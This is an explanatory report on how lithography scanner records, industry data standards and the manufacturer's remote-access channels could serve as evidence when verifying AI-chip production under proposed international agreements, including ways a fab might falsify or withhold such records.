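# Lithography scanner records as evidence of chip production

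## What a lithography scanner does and what its records are asked to prove

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. It uses light to project the image of a patterned plate, called a reticle or mask, onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. A modern processor consists of dozens of stacked, patterned layers, so each wafer returns to a scanner many times during its months in the chip factory, or fab.

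For every wafer, a scanner records which reticle it used and the settings it ran. Engineers rely on these records to trace defects and keep the scanners tuned.

The same entries might also serve as evidence of chip production, though nobody designed them for that. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would track or limit the production of AI chips. Each would require a fab or a state to declare what it makes, and someone else to check the declaration. Every wafer used to make advanced chips passes through scanners, so their logs are an obvious record to check, but it is less clear how far a verifier could trust them.

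### From bare wafer to patterned layer

Wafers in leading fabs are 300 millimetres across. They travel in lots, groups of up to 25 that share a carrier and go through each step together.

Each wafer in such a lot first goes through a track, a machine normally docked to the scanner. The track coats the wafer with resist, a polymer whose solubility changes when light strikes it, and bakes the film dry. A robot arm then loads the wafer into the scanner. Before any exposure, sensors find the alignment marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the surface, and the scanner calculates corrections for that wafer. *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a product page from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the scanner market, describes a separate measuring position inside the machine, which lets it measure one wafer while exposing another.

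The scanner then prints the wafer one exposure field at a time. A narrow strip of light sweeps across the reticle while the wafer moves in step, and the optics shrink the pattern, usually to a quarter of its size. On ASML's machine the largest field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The wafer's surface is about 82 times as large, so the scanner steps across it and prints the same image dozens of times. An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through the scanner, with all its fields exposed.

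After exposure the wafer goes back to the track, where developer fluid washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. Other machines etch the material under the openings, strip the remaining resist and lay down new films. Then the fab coats the wafer again and sends it to a scanner for the next layer. Because etching and deposition happen outside the scanner, its log can show that it printed a wafer but not that the wafer survived the later steps.

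A recipe is the set of stored settings for exposing one layer of one product: dose, focus, illumination, field layout and alignment. Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of wafer area, measured in millijoules per square centimetre. It matters when counting wafers because a resist that needs more light generally slows the scanner down. ASML's hourly output figure for the 3600D holds only at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Engineers also monitor overlay, which is how accurately one printed layer lines up with those beneath it. On advanced chips, they can tolerate an error of a few nanometres at most.

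### Two kinds of light, and layers that need several exposures

Scanners come in two main kinds. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 or 248 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, produced by a tin plasma. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so these scanners work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

Wavelength sets a floor on how fine a pattern one exposure can print. Optical engineers write the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, as

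half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect) and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners because they hold a film of water between lens and wafer, reach an aperture of 1.35 at 193 nanometres. That puts their limit near 36 nanometres. ASML's EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33, and its limit comes out near 10.

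A fab can get below the resolution limit by multiple patterning, which splits one layer over several exposures. In the simplest version, the fab puts every second line on one reticle and the remaining lines on another. It exposes the wafer with the first reticle and etches it, then coats the wafer again and repeats the process with the second. Any overlay error between the two exposures makes the spacing in the finished layer uneven. Other versions grow extra lines along the edges of printed ones and need fewer exposures. Because the number of exposures per layer varies, two fabs making comparable chips may log quite different totals.

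Multiple patterning also lets a fab make AI chips without an EUV scanner. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips this way in 2022. ("7 nm" names a generation of manufacturing technology, not necessarily the size of any part of the chip.) The method raises the cost of each wafer and lowers the share of working chips, and AEI argues that it would not make economic sense for TSMC or Samsung. A government that wants chips badly enough can use it anyway. An agreement that collected logs only from EUV scanners would therefore miss this production entirely. It would also cover only part of the work in a fab that has EUV scanners, since ASML sells them as a complement to its immersion scanners and many layers of an advanced chip are still made with DUV.

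A scanner's log may not reveal who ultimately receives the chips. TSMC and SMIC are foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, while NVIDIA designs chips and owns no fab. The foundry holds the reticles and knows who placed the order, but the customer of record may be a front for another company. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained thousands of leading-edge TSMC wafers through Bitmain, its affiliate Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. Even if TSMC's scanners had logged every one of those wafers correctly, the logs would have contained no sign of Huawei's involvement.

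### What published proposals ask of fabs

The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Article VI of the draft treaty covers chip production. Under it, monitors track each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Fabs that the monitors cannot track must stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council may also cap annual output.

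Article VI does not mention tool logs. It leaves its monitoring methods and its definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written. The annex would have to supply a method of counting, because a yearly cap can't be enforced without one.

The notes to the article make telling chips apart sound easier than the article's own logic allows. They say AI chips are easy to distinguish from smartphone chips, for example, because AI chips have specialised matrix-multiplying circuits and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory. But that memory consists of separate chips, which a packaging plant joins to the processor after it leaves the fab, so one of these two signs is missing at the scanner. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book on which the institute's proposal draws, has much the same notes and doesn't mention tool logs either. Both versions name EUV machines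 among the key inputs to monitor. Both also consider a fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, under which monitors would have to confirm that working fabs make only other kinds. To do that, monitors would have to identify the chips being made, because counting wafers would not be enough.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a broader catalogue from the same institute, rates the feasibility of many possible measures. For chip production it proposes a registry of facilities, chain-of-custody documents, and tracking of materials and equipment, including EUV machines. Measures inside the fab include inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Inspectors would check that a plant has its declared capacity and does no unauthorised production, which the catalogue rates as highly feasible in under a year. None of these fab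 entries mentions tool logs, which is a little surprising because the catalogue proposes a very similar record for data centres. Operators would keep a registry of what their chips have computed, and a verifier would rerun part of the work to see whether the results match. Perhaps the difference is that nobody can rerun an exposure, since the wafer has already been made into chips.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe the purpose of fab inspections more clearly. Inspectors might confirm that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. The paper again doesn't mention tool logs. Checking what a working fab makes is harder than verifying that a fab has shut down. The paper rates the technology for the first as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort,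 and the technology for the second as high.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. This needs no data from the fab beyond a count of its machines, but it gives only an upper limit. Suppose a fab with ten EUV scanners makes 3,000 passes a day on each and declares 2,000. The declaration is below the limit, so the limit can't reveal the undeclared third. To find it, a verifier needs evidence of how much the scanners were used, which their logs contain. The paper does discuss activity logs, but it means those kept by AI chips in data centres. It lists doctored logs among the ways to defeat an inspection there, and a scanner's log could be doctored too.

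Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to the idea. His appendix on AI chips considers a state that reports its chip-making machines honestly but under-reports their output. To counter this, he suggests "in-line instrumentation" on the machines or their power systems, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the fab. In-line instrumentation would measure production at the machine, as a scanner's log does, but it is equipment installed for verification, while the log is the fab's own record, kept for its own purposes. Using the log avoids attaching outside hardware to a very delicate tool, but it leaves the data, at least at first, in the hands of the party under inspection.

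Arms control offers a precedent for handing over machine data of this sort. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests and had to supply the playback equipment and format descriptions needed to read it. Scher and colleagues cite this in their commentary on Article VII, which covers the use of AI chips in data centres. They do not extend it to fabs, though a duty to explain the format would be just as useful there. The comparison is imperfect because, as Baker notes, the parties to such treaties also tracked test flights by radar. A verifier has no comparable way to observe the inside of a scanner, so any independent check has to come from elsewhere in the fab.

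The most recent survey, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), sorts the measures in eight proposals into a taxonomy. Six of the proposals include some tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but no row in the survey's tables concerns tool logs, which confirms how little attention the subject has had. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the tracking of new chips technically sufficient today, because so few companies make the essential parts and because, at worst, production can stop. Their argument assumes that every chip enters the tracking system at fabrication, which is false if a fab hides part of its output.

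Other research concerns whether the chips themselves are what they should be. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect tampering between design and manufacture, and concludes that no single technique protects well enough. It favours neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. A scheme built on scanner logs would probably need both as well.

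### Three claims and three tests

A declaration about a fab can contain three claims, and a log supports them unequally.

The simplest claim to check against scanner records is how many wafers went through the scanners. The log is close to direct evidence of this, since scanners count passes anyway. It is less direct evidence of what the fab made, because a verifier has to infer the product from the reticle identity and recipe in the log. A third claim is that the fab or the state made nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. No number of declared wafers can establish that they made nothing else, because a single undeclared wafer would refute it.

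According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency's older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites in four countries, and in three of them it had learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence services. Baker's appendix distinguishes three corresponding ways to hide chip production: understating output on declared machines, running undeclared machines in a declared fab, and operating undeclared fabs. Logs from declared scanners are directly relevant to understated output. For hidden machines and fabs, he relies on other tools, such as inspections, monitoring of equipment sales, and satellites.

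Whatever the claim, a verifier has to put the same three questions to the record behind it.

- Is it authentic? The record must come from the scanner it names, and nobody may have altered it since.
- Is it accurate? The entries must match what physically happened. An untouched log can still be false, for instance if staff load one reticle under another's identity.
- Is it complete? The record must include every exposure that the claim covers, with no missing days and no missing scanners.

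A log can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Digital signatures help establish authenticity, but they don't reveal a mislabelled reticle. Completeness is the hardest to judge from the log alone, because it depends on where the verifier draws the boundary of the fab. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track carrying wafers from one to the other. A verifier with perfect logs from only one building might find wafers that seem to skip layers, and would have to ask where the missing exposures took place.

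## What a scanner records and where the fab keeps it

Scanner records are spread across several systems. The scanner's own computer records what the machine does, often in more detail than anyone reads. The track keeps a separate record of the same wafers, and the light source's controller keeps its own records. The host system, the fab's software for sending jobs to tools and collecting their reports, holds a shorter record organised by lot. A verifier who asks for "the scanner log" could receive any of these, and their contents differ.

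ASML (2026) says its machines generate terabytes of data, but very little of it is relevant to a production declaration. The relevant records are easiest to follow in the order they are created as one lot is processed.

### Before the first exposure

A lot's visit starts with a job, an order from the host to process certain wafers with a certain recipe. The scanner stores the lot's name, the recipe's name and the time. The recipe may already be on the scanner, or the host may send it with the job. Its master copy may be on another computer. The Japanese scanner maker Nikon offers a server for some of its machines, where engineers can write and edit recipes outside the cleanroom. It also offers an option that checks whether a scanner is using the right version of a recipe file. A verifier can't establish the settings from the recipe name in a log, because a fab can edit a recipe and keep its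 name, so the verifier also needs the recipe file as it stood on the day.

Wafers reach the scanner through the track, so their carrier normally docks at the track, which reads the carrier's tag. Nikon offers a carrier opener for the scanner itself, but only for maintenance. Another Nikon option passes each wafer's identity between the track and the scanner at handover.

An ASML patent, *Individual wafer history storage for overlay corrections*, describes two ways a scanner can identify a wafer. The scanner can read a mark on the wafer itself, or it can combine the lot's code with the wafer's place in the sequence. The two methods are nearly equivalent for production control but not for verification, because the second produces the same record even if someone replaces the seventh wafer with an undeclared one.

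The reticle arrives in a protective pod. Nikon's options include a reader for the pod's tag and several barcode readers for the reticles, and on some models the software enters the reticle's name in a library table as soon as its case is loaded. The scanner can then report the reticle's location and state. The barcode is only a label, and the scanner doesn't identify a reticle from its circuit pattern. But it measures a few physical properties to correct for them. Nikon's machines can track how a reticle heats up and cools down, and compensate for the distortion of an individual reticle. Those corrections are weak evidence of which reticle was in the machine, but they don't depend on the label.

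### On the wafer stage

The scanner uses the alignment marks to calculate how far each wafer has shifted, rotated or stretched. It can't measure every mark, because measuring a wafer must take no longer than exposing the one before it, according to *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*, a case study from the software company MathWorks. In the earlier example fab, each of the ten EUV scanners makes 3,000 passes a day, so it gets a new wafer every 28.8 seconds and has to collect all of that wafer's alignment and height data within that time.

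*Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure* (Berghuis, 2017), a Delft thesis written at ASML, describes how the company's NXT immersion scanners use the height map. A sensor measures height differences across the wafer, which range from a few hundred nanometres to micrometres. Software then divides the map into exposure fields and calculates how the stage should rise, fall and tilt during each scan. The scanner also checks for contamination, which can throw an area out of focus. Slides by van den Ende (2022), a manager of data products at ASML, show a tool that combines several wafers into one heat map of contamination, so at least some of these results are kept after the scanner moves on to the next wafer.

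The scanner also records dose and focus for each field. One Nikon option checks each lot's exposure log and lists every field in which the dose, the focus or the synchronisation between the moving stages went outside the user's limits, with the reason, so the log must hold values for individual fields. Nikon doesn't mark this option for any of its immersion scanners, so the newest machines may handle the same data differently. A recipe can also set separate dose and focus values for up to 255 individual fields. If a wafer in the example fab has 80 fields, a 25-wafer lot produces 2,000 field exposures, and the whole fab produces 2.4 million a day.

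Field-level data can also correct a miscount. Nikon sells a quick reticle change feature for double exposure, in which the scanner swaps reticles while the wafer stays on the stage. The fields are exposed twice, but this still counts as one exposure pass. A record with one line per field would show the second exposure, which could be missing from a record with one line per wafer.

The light source is a separate machine, often from a different supplier, with sensors that measure the energy and spectrum of its pulses. Energy is useful because it is physically related to the area exposed. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a full 26 by 33 millimetre field takes about 257 millijoules at the wafer. But the source also fires when no product wafer is present. For example, Nikon's scheduling software runs illumination calibrations and laser checks at set times. Total pulses therefore somewhat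 overstate production and give only an upper limit on it.

### Events, errors and the end of the lot

The scanner also keeps a running list of events. Liu's (2022) Leiden thesis, *Pattern Mining Enabled Scanner Event-based Quantitative Analysis of Lithography Scanner Productivity Performance*, also written at ASML, shows the columns of one such list. Each line has the machine's number, a time to the nearest second, an event code and two text descriptions. A second table has one row per lot, with the lot's identifier, its start and end, the start of its first wafer, the end of its last, and yes-or-no entries for whether the scanner changed the reticle or the illumination. Those are only the columns that Liu needed, out of many more.

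Liu's data contained 2,672,428 events and 5,659 lots, or roughly 470 events per lot. At that rate, a scanner that processes 120 lots a day, as in the example fab, would record about 57,000 events daily. ASML's specialists told Liu that some events relevant to the time between lots were missing from the table and would have to come from other sources.

After an error, the scanner may repeat a measurement, reject a wafer, abort the lot or stop altogether. Rejected wafers matter to a verifier because they are part of the difference between the number of wafers that entered the scanner and the number that left it with a usable layer, but Berghuis found ASML's data on wafer rejections and lot aborts inconsistent and left them out. The stoppage data were better, though for about half the entries Berghuis had no information on whether the machine had been in production at the time. Of the six stoppages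 longer than 20 hours, three happened during testing and one during an earthquake. The diagnostic tool had no information on the other two.

In *Process Mining Applied to the Test Process of Wafer Steppers in ASML*, Rozinat, de Jong and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology and ASML applied process mining, which reconstructs how a process ran from recorded events, to the tests that scanners undergo in ASML's factory before shipping. Their logs therefore contain no chip production. Each line contains a machine number, a start time, an end time and a four-letter code for the test. They chose 24 machines from a larger set, with a total of 154,966 events.

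The log recorded only what software did, so assembly and calibration done by hand showed up as idle time. In the excerpt the paper prints, one test ends just before 6 p.m. and the next begins at 7:15 a.m., and nothing in the log explains the thirteen hours between. The paper lists possible causes of such gaps, including a queue of tests that ran out overnight, a wait for parts, and an inexperienced operator reading the instructions. A gap in a chip fab's log could have equally ordinary causes.

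They also needed a key to the codes, so ASML gave them a document that assigned tests to the planned steps of the process. It covered only 184 of the 360 codes in the log, and 49 of those belonged to more than one step, so only 135 codes, a little over a third of the total, matched a single step. Most of the codes without a step were for extra tests that engineers ran to diagnose a failure.

The longer version of the study, *Process Mining of Test Processes*, adds conformance checking, which compares the logged order of events with the order that a reference model prescribes. A verifier could similarly compare a fab's logs with its declared sequence of layers. But ASML's actual testing turned out to be much more complicated than the company's own model of it. Honest work often departs from the plan, so a verifier would need to learn what ordinary departures look like before treating any of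 them as suspicious. Shi (2019) made a start on this in *Anomaly detection and diagnosis in ASML event log using attentional LSTM network* by training a neural network on the logs of successful tests to flag events that didn't fit.

Some physical changes leave no direct entry in the records. In *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, Nijenhuis (2025) tried to identify from ASML's data when fabs had replaced a wafer table, the part that holds the wafer. On older dry machines, which expose wafers without a film of water, a fab may buy the part from another supplier or skip the standard recovery procedure, and ASML may then have no clear sign of the swap. With only 64 confirmed cases, Nijenhuis found that diagnostic tests combined with data on the machine's productivity identified swaps better than the tests alone.

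When the last wafer leaves, the scanner closes the job and sends the host an end-of-lot report. This report is the most convenient record for counting because it lists the lot, recipe, reticle and times together. It is a summary, so a verifier who receives nothing else cannot check it against the underlying events.

### The standards that carry the data

Fabs buy tools from many makers and run them from one host computer, so the tools and the host must share communication standards. SEMI, the semiconductor equipment industry's association, publishes these as a numbered series.

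The basic link is called SECS/GEM. SEMI E5 defines the messages and gives each a stream number for its subject and a function number for its purpose. For example, a tool reports an event with S6F11 (stream 6, function 11). E37 covers sending these messages over an ordinary computer network, while the older E4 used a serial cable. E30, known as GEM, defines how a tool should behave on the link, including how it raises alarms and accepts commands.

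GEM lets each fab configure which events a scanner reports to the host and which values accompany each event. One fab may attach the reticle's identity to every wafer report while another, with an identical scanner, leaves it out. Two honest fabs could therefore submit data that nobody can compare, so an agreement that relied on host records would have to specify which events and values to report.

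More standards came in with the automation of 300-millimetre fabs. E87 covers carriers, and E90 tracks each wafer's location and processing state. E40 defines a process job, which says which wafers get which recipe, and E94 defines a control job, which groups process jobs and sets their order. E109 tracks reticles in roughly the way E90 tracks wafers. Nikon sells a software package for its immersion scanners that supports E40, E87, E90 and E109. Its scanners use E87 for the reject carrier, a separate container for wafers that the machine processed abnormally. Such a wafer can also go back to the track, and another option then sends a signal with it so that the track doesn't treat it as properly exposed.

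E10 sorts a tool's hours into six states: productive, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. Under E116, the tool itself reports whether it is busy, idle or blocked. A scanner can detect that it is busy but not whether the wafers are for sale or for an experiment, so the split between productive and engineering time depends on how the fab classifies the work.

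SECS/GEM suits job control better than heavy data collection, so SEMI has a second connection for collecting data, called Equipment Data Acquisition, or Interface A. Several programs can subscribe to it at once, each with its own plan of which values to collect and how often. Nikon offers it on seven of the eight immersion models in its list. In principle, a verifier's computer could subscribe too and receive data without going through the host, though the fab would still administer the access.

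Canon, the third big scanner maker, doesn't sell immersion or EUV machines, but its scanners print less demanding layers. Its patent applications address the same problem of getting data out. *Lithography Apparatus, And Method Of Manufacturing Article* (Kotoku and Haginiwa, 2015) describes a scanner that selects part of its log and sends it to the machine that will process the wafer next. *Information Processing Method and Information Processing Apparatus* (Itai, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2011) describes a unit that accepts or rejects each request for data.

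A third application, *Data Transmission Method, Non-Transitory Storage Medium, Data Transmission Device, Lithography Apparatus* (2017), may be the most useful for verification. It describes storing a table that matches identifiers in the scanner's log with identifiers that outside equipment also uses. Anyone comparing a raw scanner file with a host record may need such a table to tell that two entries concern the same lot. A patent application doesn't show that Canon built any of this. Canon's *Service for Semiconductor Lithography Equipment* describes an actual support product, Lithography Plus, which can connect to a fab's process-control equipment.

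### One lot, message by message

The sequence below follows an invented lot of 25 wafers through one EUV scanner in the example fab. The message codes come from SEMI E5, but the times are made up, and a real fab might order some steps differently.

1. **09:58.** The carrier docks at the track. The track reads its tag and reports the carrier's identity to the host (S6F11), and the host tells it to proceed (S3F17). The track finds wafers in all 25 slots and reports that too.
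2. **09:59.** The host sends the scanner the recipe for this layer (S7F3).
3. **10:00.** The reticle arrives. The scanner reads its barcode and reports the result (S6F11), which the host compares with the reticle it planned to use.
4. **10:01.** The host creates a process job that names the recipe and the wafers (S16F11), and a control job that puts it in the queue (S14F9).
5. **10:03.** The track hands over the first wafer. The scanner reports its arrival (S6F11), finds the alignment marks and maps the surface.
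6. **10:04.** Exposure begins. The scanner sends the host nothing about individual fields, but writes their dose and focus values to its own files. Another wafer follows every 28.8 seconds.
7. **10:10.** The scanner can't find the alignment marks on wafer 13. It sends an alarm (S5F1) and returns the wafer to the track unexposed.
8. **10:16.** The last wafer leaves. The scanner reports that the job is complete (S6F11), and the host records the layer as finished on 24 wafers.

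The track counted 25 wafers on this visit, but the scanner exposed only 24. At 80 fields per wafer, the scanner's files should hold 1,920 field exposures. Suppose the fab then strips the resist from wafer 13, coats it again and exposes it successfully an hour later. The scanner has now logged 26 arrivals for 25 wafers. Every honest fab will have counts that differ like this, so a verifier should check whether the records account for the differences. Here, an alarm, a rejection and a second visit account for the extra arrival.

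Real lots don't follow one another this neatly either. Nikon's scanners can start preparing the next job before the current one has finished, and can run several smaller jobs as one, so counting jobs is a poor substitute for counting wafers.

### What the scanner measures and what the fab enters

Some of these entries are sensor measurements: the position of the scanner's stages, the energy of the light, the height of the wafer and the location of the alignment marks. Others are names for the lot, product and layer, which people or the host supplied. The scanner would work just as well if all of these names were false, so relying on them means trusting the fab.

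Barcodes and tags fall in between. A sensor reads them, but the fab attaches them. Suppose an engineer gives the reticle for an AI chip the barcode of a reticle for a phone chip. The scanner reads the barcode correctly, and the host finds that it matches the job. The log then shows a phone chip, along with accurate dose and alignment values for an AI chip. The automatic checks don't help, because they are meant to prevent mistakes. Nikon describes the process-job standard as a way to ensure that wafers get the correct recipe, but the check only compares one entry with another, so it passes if the fab has falsified both consistently.

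| Data stream | Finest detail | Where it originates | Origin of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and recipe | Job; some settings by field | Host or recipe server | Entered |
| Carrier identity | Carrier | Track | Read from a tag |
| Wafer identity | Wafer | Track or scanner | Read from the wafer, or deduced from its place in the lot |
| Reticle identity | Each loading | Scanner | Read from a barcode |
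| Alignment | Mark | Scanner | Measured |
| Height map | Point on the wafer | Scanner | Measured |
| Dose and focus | Field | Scanner | Measured, against entered targets |
| Light source | Pulse | Source controller | Measured |
| Events and errors | Second | Scanner | Written by the scanner's software |
| End-of-lot report | Lot | Scanner, then host | Mixed |
| Overlay | Mark, on some wafers | Separate measuring tool | Measured |

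Measured values can be wrong too. HGP Auction, which sells used industrial equipment, published a test sheet for an old ASML scanner. It lists a stage repeatability of exactly zero and notes that this may not be accurate. The tester also doubts two of the focus results because the machine had exposed wafers on only one of its two chucks, which hold the wafers. A second measurement can often expose accidental errors like these, but it can't show whether a lot's name is correct.

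The last row of the table is easy to misread because alignment and overlay are easily confused. The scanner measures alignment before exposure, using existing marks. A separate tool measures overlay once the new layer is there, and only on some of the wafers. *Active Learning for overlay prediction in semi-conductor manufacturing* (van Garderen, 2018) explains that overlay measurements are slow and costly. The thesis used just over two thousand of them, from about a thousand wafers that four scanners had processed in three weeks. *Methods of Determining Corrections for a Patterning Process* (2022), an ASML patent, also says that overlay measurements are generally not available for every wafer.

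An overlay measurement is good evidence that a wafer received a given layer, because a machine other than the scanner has examined the printed pattern. A missing measurement is very weak evidence that the wafer did not receive the layer. ASML has developed software that predicts overlay for every wafer from the scanner's alignment data, as MathWorks describes, so a fab could hand over a complete table of overlay values in which most are predictions. The predictions would agree with the scanner's records because they were derived from them, so the agreement would confirm nothing. A verifier should ask which values a separate tool measured.

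### How long the records last, and what outsiders can't read

How long a record is kept depends on what it is for. The wafer-history patent proposes storing the position errors from one layer so that the scanner can correct for them on a later one, which requires keeping the data at least until the wafer returns. Berghuis could use an ASML database to retrieve errors from customers' scanners for the year to October 2016. The auctioned scanner's test sheet, with results from September 2012, still includes an overlay test from January 2005. These are individual cases, and none involves the bulky field-by-field files that a verifier would most want. Because those files may not be kept, an agreement should set a retention period for them.

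Fabs and their suppliers have their own reasons to combine these records. To find the causes of errors, Koopman, van Haren and Beltman describe building a database that links data about a wafer's history in the fab and the scanner to its alignment and overlay results. A verifier would want almost the same database for a different purpose. But the people who know how to interpret the data don't publish everything. Liu and the Eindhoven researchers anonymised the codes in their logs, and Berghuis kept the list of error codes confidential. According to van Garderen, even ASML's analysts didn't know the fab's policy for controlling overlay, which was a company secret. An outsider can therefore know which fields a scanner log contains but still be unable to interpret the entries.

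ASML gathers event logs from thousands of machines in the field, according to TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*. A second copy of at least part of a scanner's record may therefore exist outside the fab's control.

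## What reaches the scanner's maker over remote connections

If ASML holds a copy of a scanner's data, the copy would be most useful for checking past production. A fab that decided in June to understate its March output could rewrite its own files, but not the copies ASML had downloaded in March. How much this helps a verifier depends on what ASML downloads and how much the fab can withhold.

### The route out of the fab

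*Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (Reback and Gerhardt, 2025) gives the fullest public outline of the connection. Eduard Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, presented it in December 2025 at a conference held by PDF Solutions, a Californian data-analysis company. According to his slides, ASML has used a network called secureWISE since 2005, and it supports all of ASML's machines.

Other equipment makers also use secureWISE. More than 100 connect to their machines in over 190 fabs through it, according to PDF Solutions (2025), which agreed in February 2025 to buy the network for $130 million. It runs in over 90 per cent of the world's 300-millimetre fabs and carries several petabytes of data a year. Without it, a fab might need a separate connection for each of its dozens of suppliers. The network could in principle also give a verifier records from the etching and deposition machines,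 whose work doesn't appear in the scanner's log.

For example, a scanner in the example fab writes one day's event log to its disk. A scheduled job then requests the file through a secureWISE server inside the fab. According to PDF Solutions' *secureWISE balancing security and access in semiconductor manufacturing*, the server verifies who is asking, checks what that user is allowed to have, scans the file for viruses and records the time of the transfer. If it finds malicious code, it quarantines the file.

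The file then travels through an encrypted tunnel to serviceNET, a private, subscriber-only network with no connection to the public internet. A second layer of encryption, the kind secure websites use, protects the data between the two endpoints. Another link takes the file from serviceNET to ASML.

These measures make it very hard for outsiders to read or alter the file on the way. They don't show that the file was accurate when the job collected it, or that the fab made every file available.

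### Who can open and close the connection

Gerhardt's slides list several kinds of access. ASML can download files on request or through scheduled jobs, which run either centrally or locally. It also uses HTTP, the protocol behind web pages, for automated performance monitoring. An ASML engineer can view a scanner's screen remotely, and can take control of it once an operator in the fab approves. ASML can also send authorised commands to the machine.

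The slides mention operator approval for taking control, but don't state whether viewing also needs it or who authorises the commands. Semiconductor Engineering's *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* describes access to secureWISE as role-based, meaning a user's permissions depend on their job.

The fab mostly controls which data leaves its site. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* describes a single interface through which the fab's administrators decide who can reach which machine. Scheduled jobs can take only the files and folders that someone has made available, and the fab can restrict access to its process data and production recipes. If ASML has no recipe files from a particular fab, the fab may never have allowed ASML to download them. To draw conclusions from missing data,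 a verifier would need to see the current and past permission settings.

Some restrictions protect ASML from the fab. The system can limit and audit access to ASML's intellectual property on the machine. A fab might therefore be willing to hand over a file that it isn't allowed to open, and the verifier would then also need ASML's consent.

Fabs also use the scheduler to manage their own files. It can copy recipe files from an editing server to the machines, move data from a machine to a repository, and then erase the originals so that the disk doesn't fill up and crash the machine. A lack of old logs on a scanner is therefore not evidence of concealment. The inspector should ask for the repository and any copies that ASML downloaded before the deletion.

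The secureWISE server keeps its own record of transfers, which a verifier could use. If ASML downloads one log a day from each of the example fab's ten scanners, the server should list 3,650 transfers a year, and a missing transfer would be easy to spot. The list would show that a file left the fab, but not what was in it. The server is in the fab, but the secureWISE team maintains and updates it, so the fab isn't the only party with access to the list. That may reassure some verifiers, but a government that distrusts American companies could object to PDF Solutions' role.

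### What ASML does with the data

ASML collects the data mainly to keep the scanners running. A stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's customer support page, so fabs have a strong reason to leave the connection open.

Much of the diagnosis is automatic. TU Eindhoven's project description says that ASML's software analyses incoming event logs in near real time and can often recommend a repair. The software compares new symptoms with its rules and with ASML's database of past failures, each described by standardised symptoms from the logs. The rules often overlap, so one failure can produce several competing diagnoses. The project aimed to help experts find and remove the redundant rules. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that support engineers now also use AI for machine diagnostics, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient.

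For the Delft thesis, Berghuis used ASML's PMA (performance, monitoring and analysis) database, which receives an entry every time an error occurs on a machine. Berghuis searched it for errors on three models of immersion scanner, whether or not ASML was responsible for them. The results included some errors that the machine had recovered from without stopping. Berghuis then picked out the 36 error types that concerned levelling, the adjustment of the wafer's height and tilt, and linked one of them to each machine's location and equipment. Berghuis, a master's student, could therefore compare a year of faults across customers' fabs from a desk at ASML.

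Berghuis points out that PMA contains nothing about times when no error occurred. This is a weakness for verification because a week with no errors in the database could mean that a scanner ran perfectly or that it stood idle, and those are the two cases a verifier most needs to tell apart.

ASML also looks at how much its machines produce. Its support page describes a database of benchmark studies and performance monitoring software that can find "potential productivity deficiencies" in a customer's fab, which would be difficult without some measure of how many wafers the machines process. According to Gerhardt's slides, the uses of equipment data include manufacturing and yield optimisation, and the amount of machine data tripled in ten years.

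### Whether wafer counts, reticle names and recipes leave the fab

The best evidence that wafer counts reach ASML is in the company's own conference slides. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers had exposed 124 million wafers on EUV scanners by the first quarter of 2023. The slides also use daily output to measure scanner productivity, so "wafers" almost certainly means exposure passes, with the same wafer counted each time it is exposed.

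A worldwide total could come from customers' annual reports to ASML, but other figures in the slides are more detailed. One chart shows the highest daily output of any single scanner for each week from the start of 2018. A scanner first exceeded 3,000 wafers in one day in February 2022, and first averaged more than 2,900 a day over a week that June. (The example fab's scanners therefore match the record from early 2022 every day.) Another chart counts the scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year. There were none in 2019, one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022.

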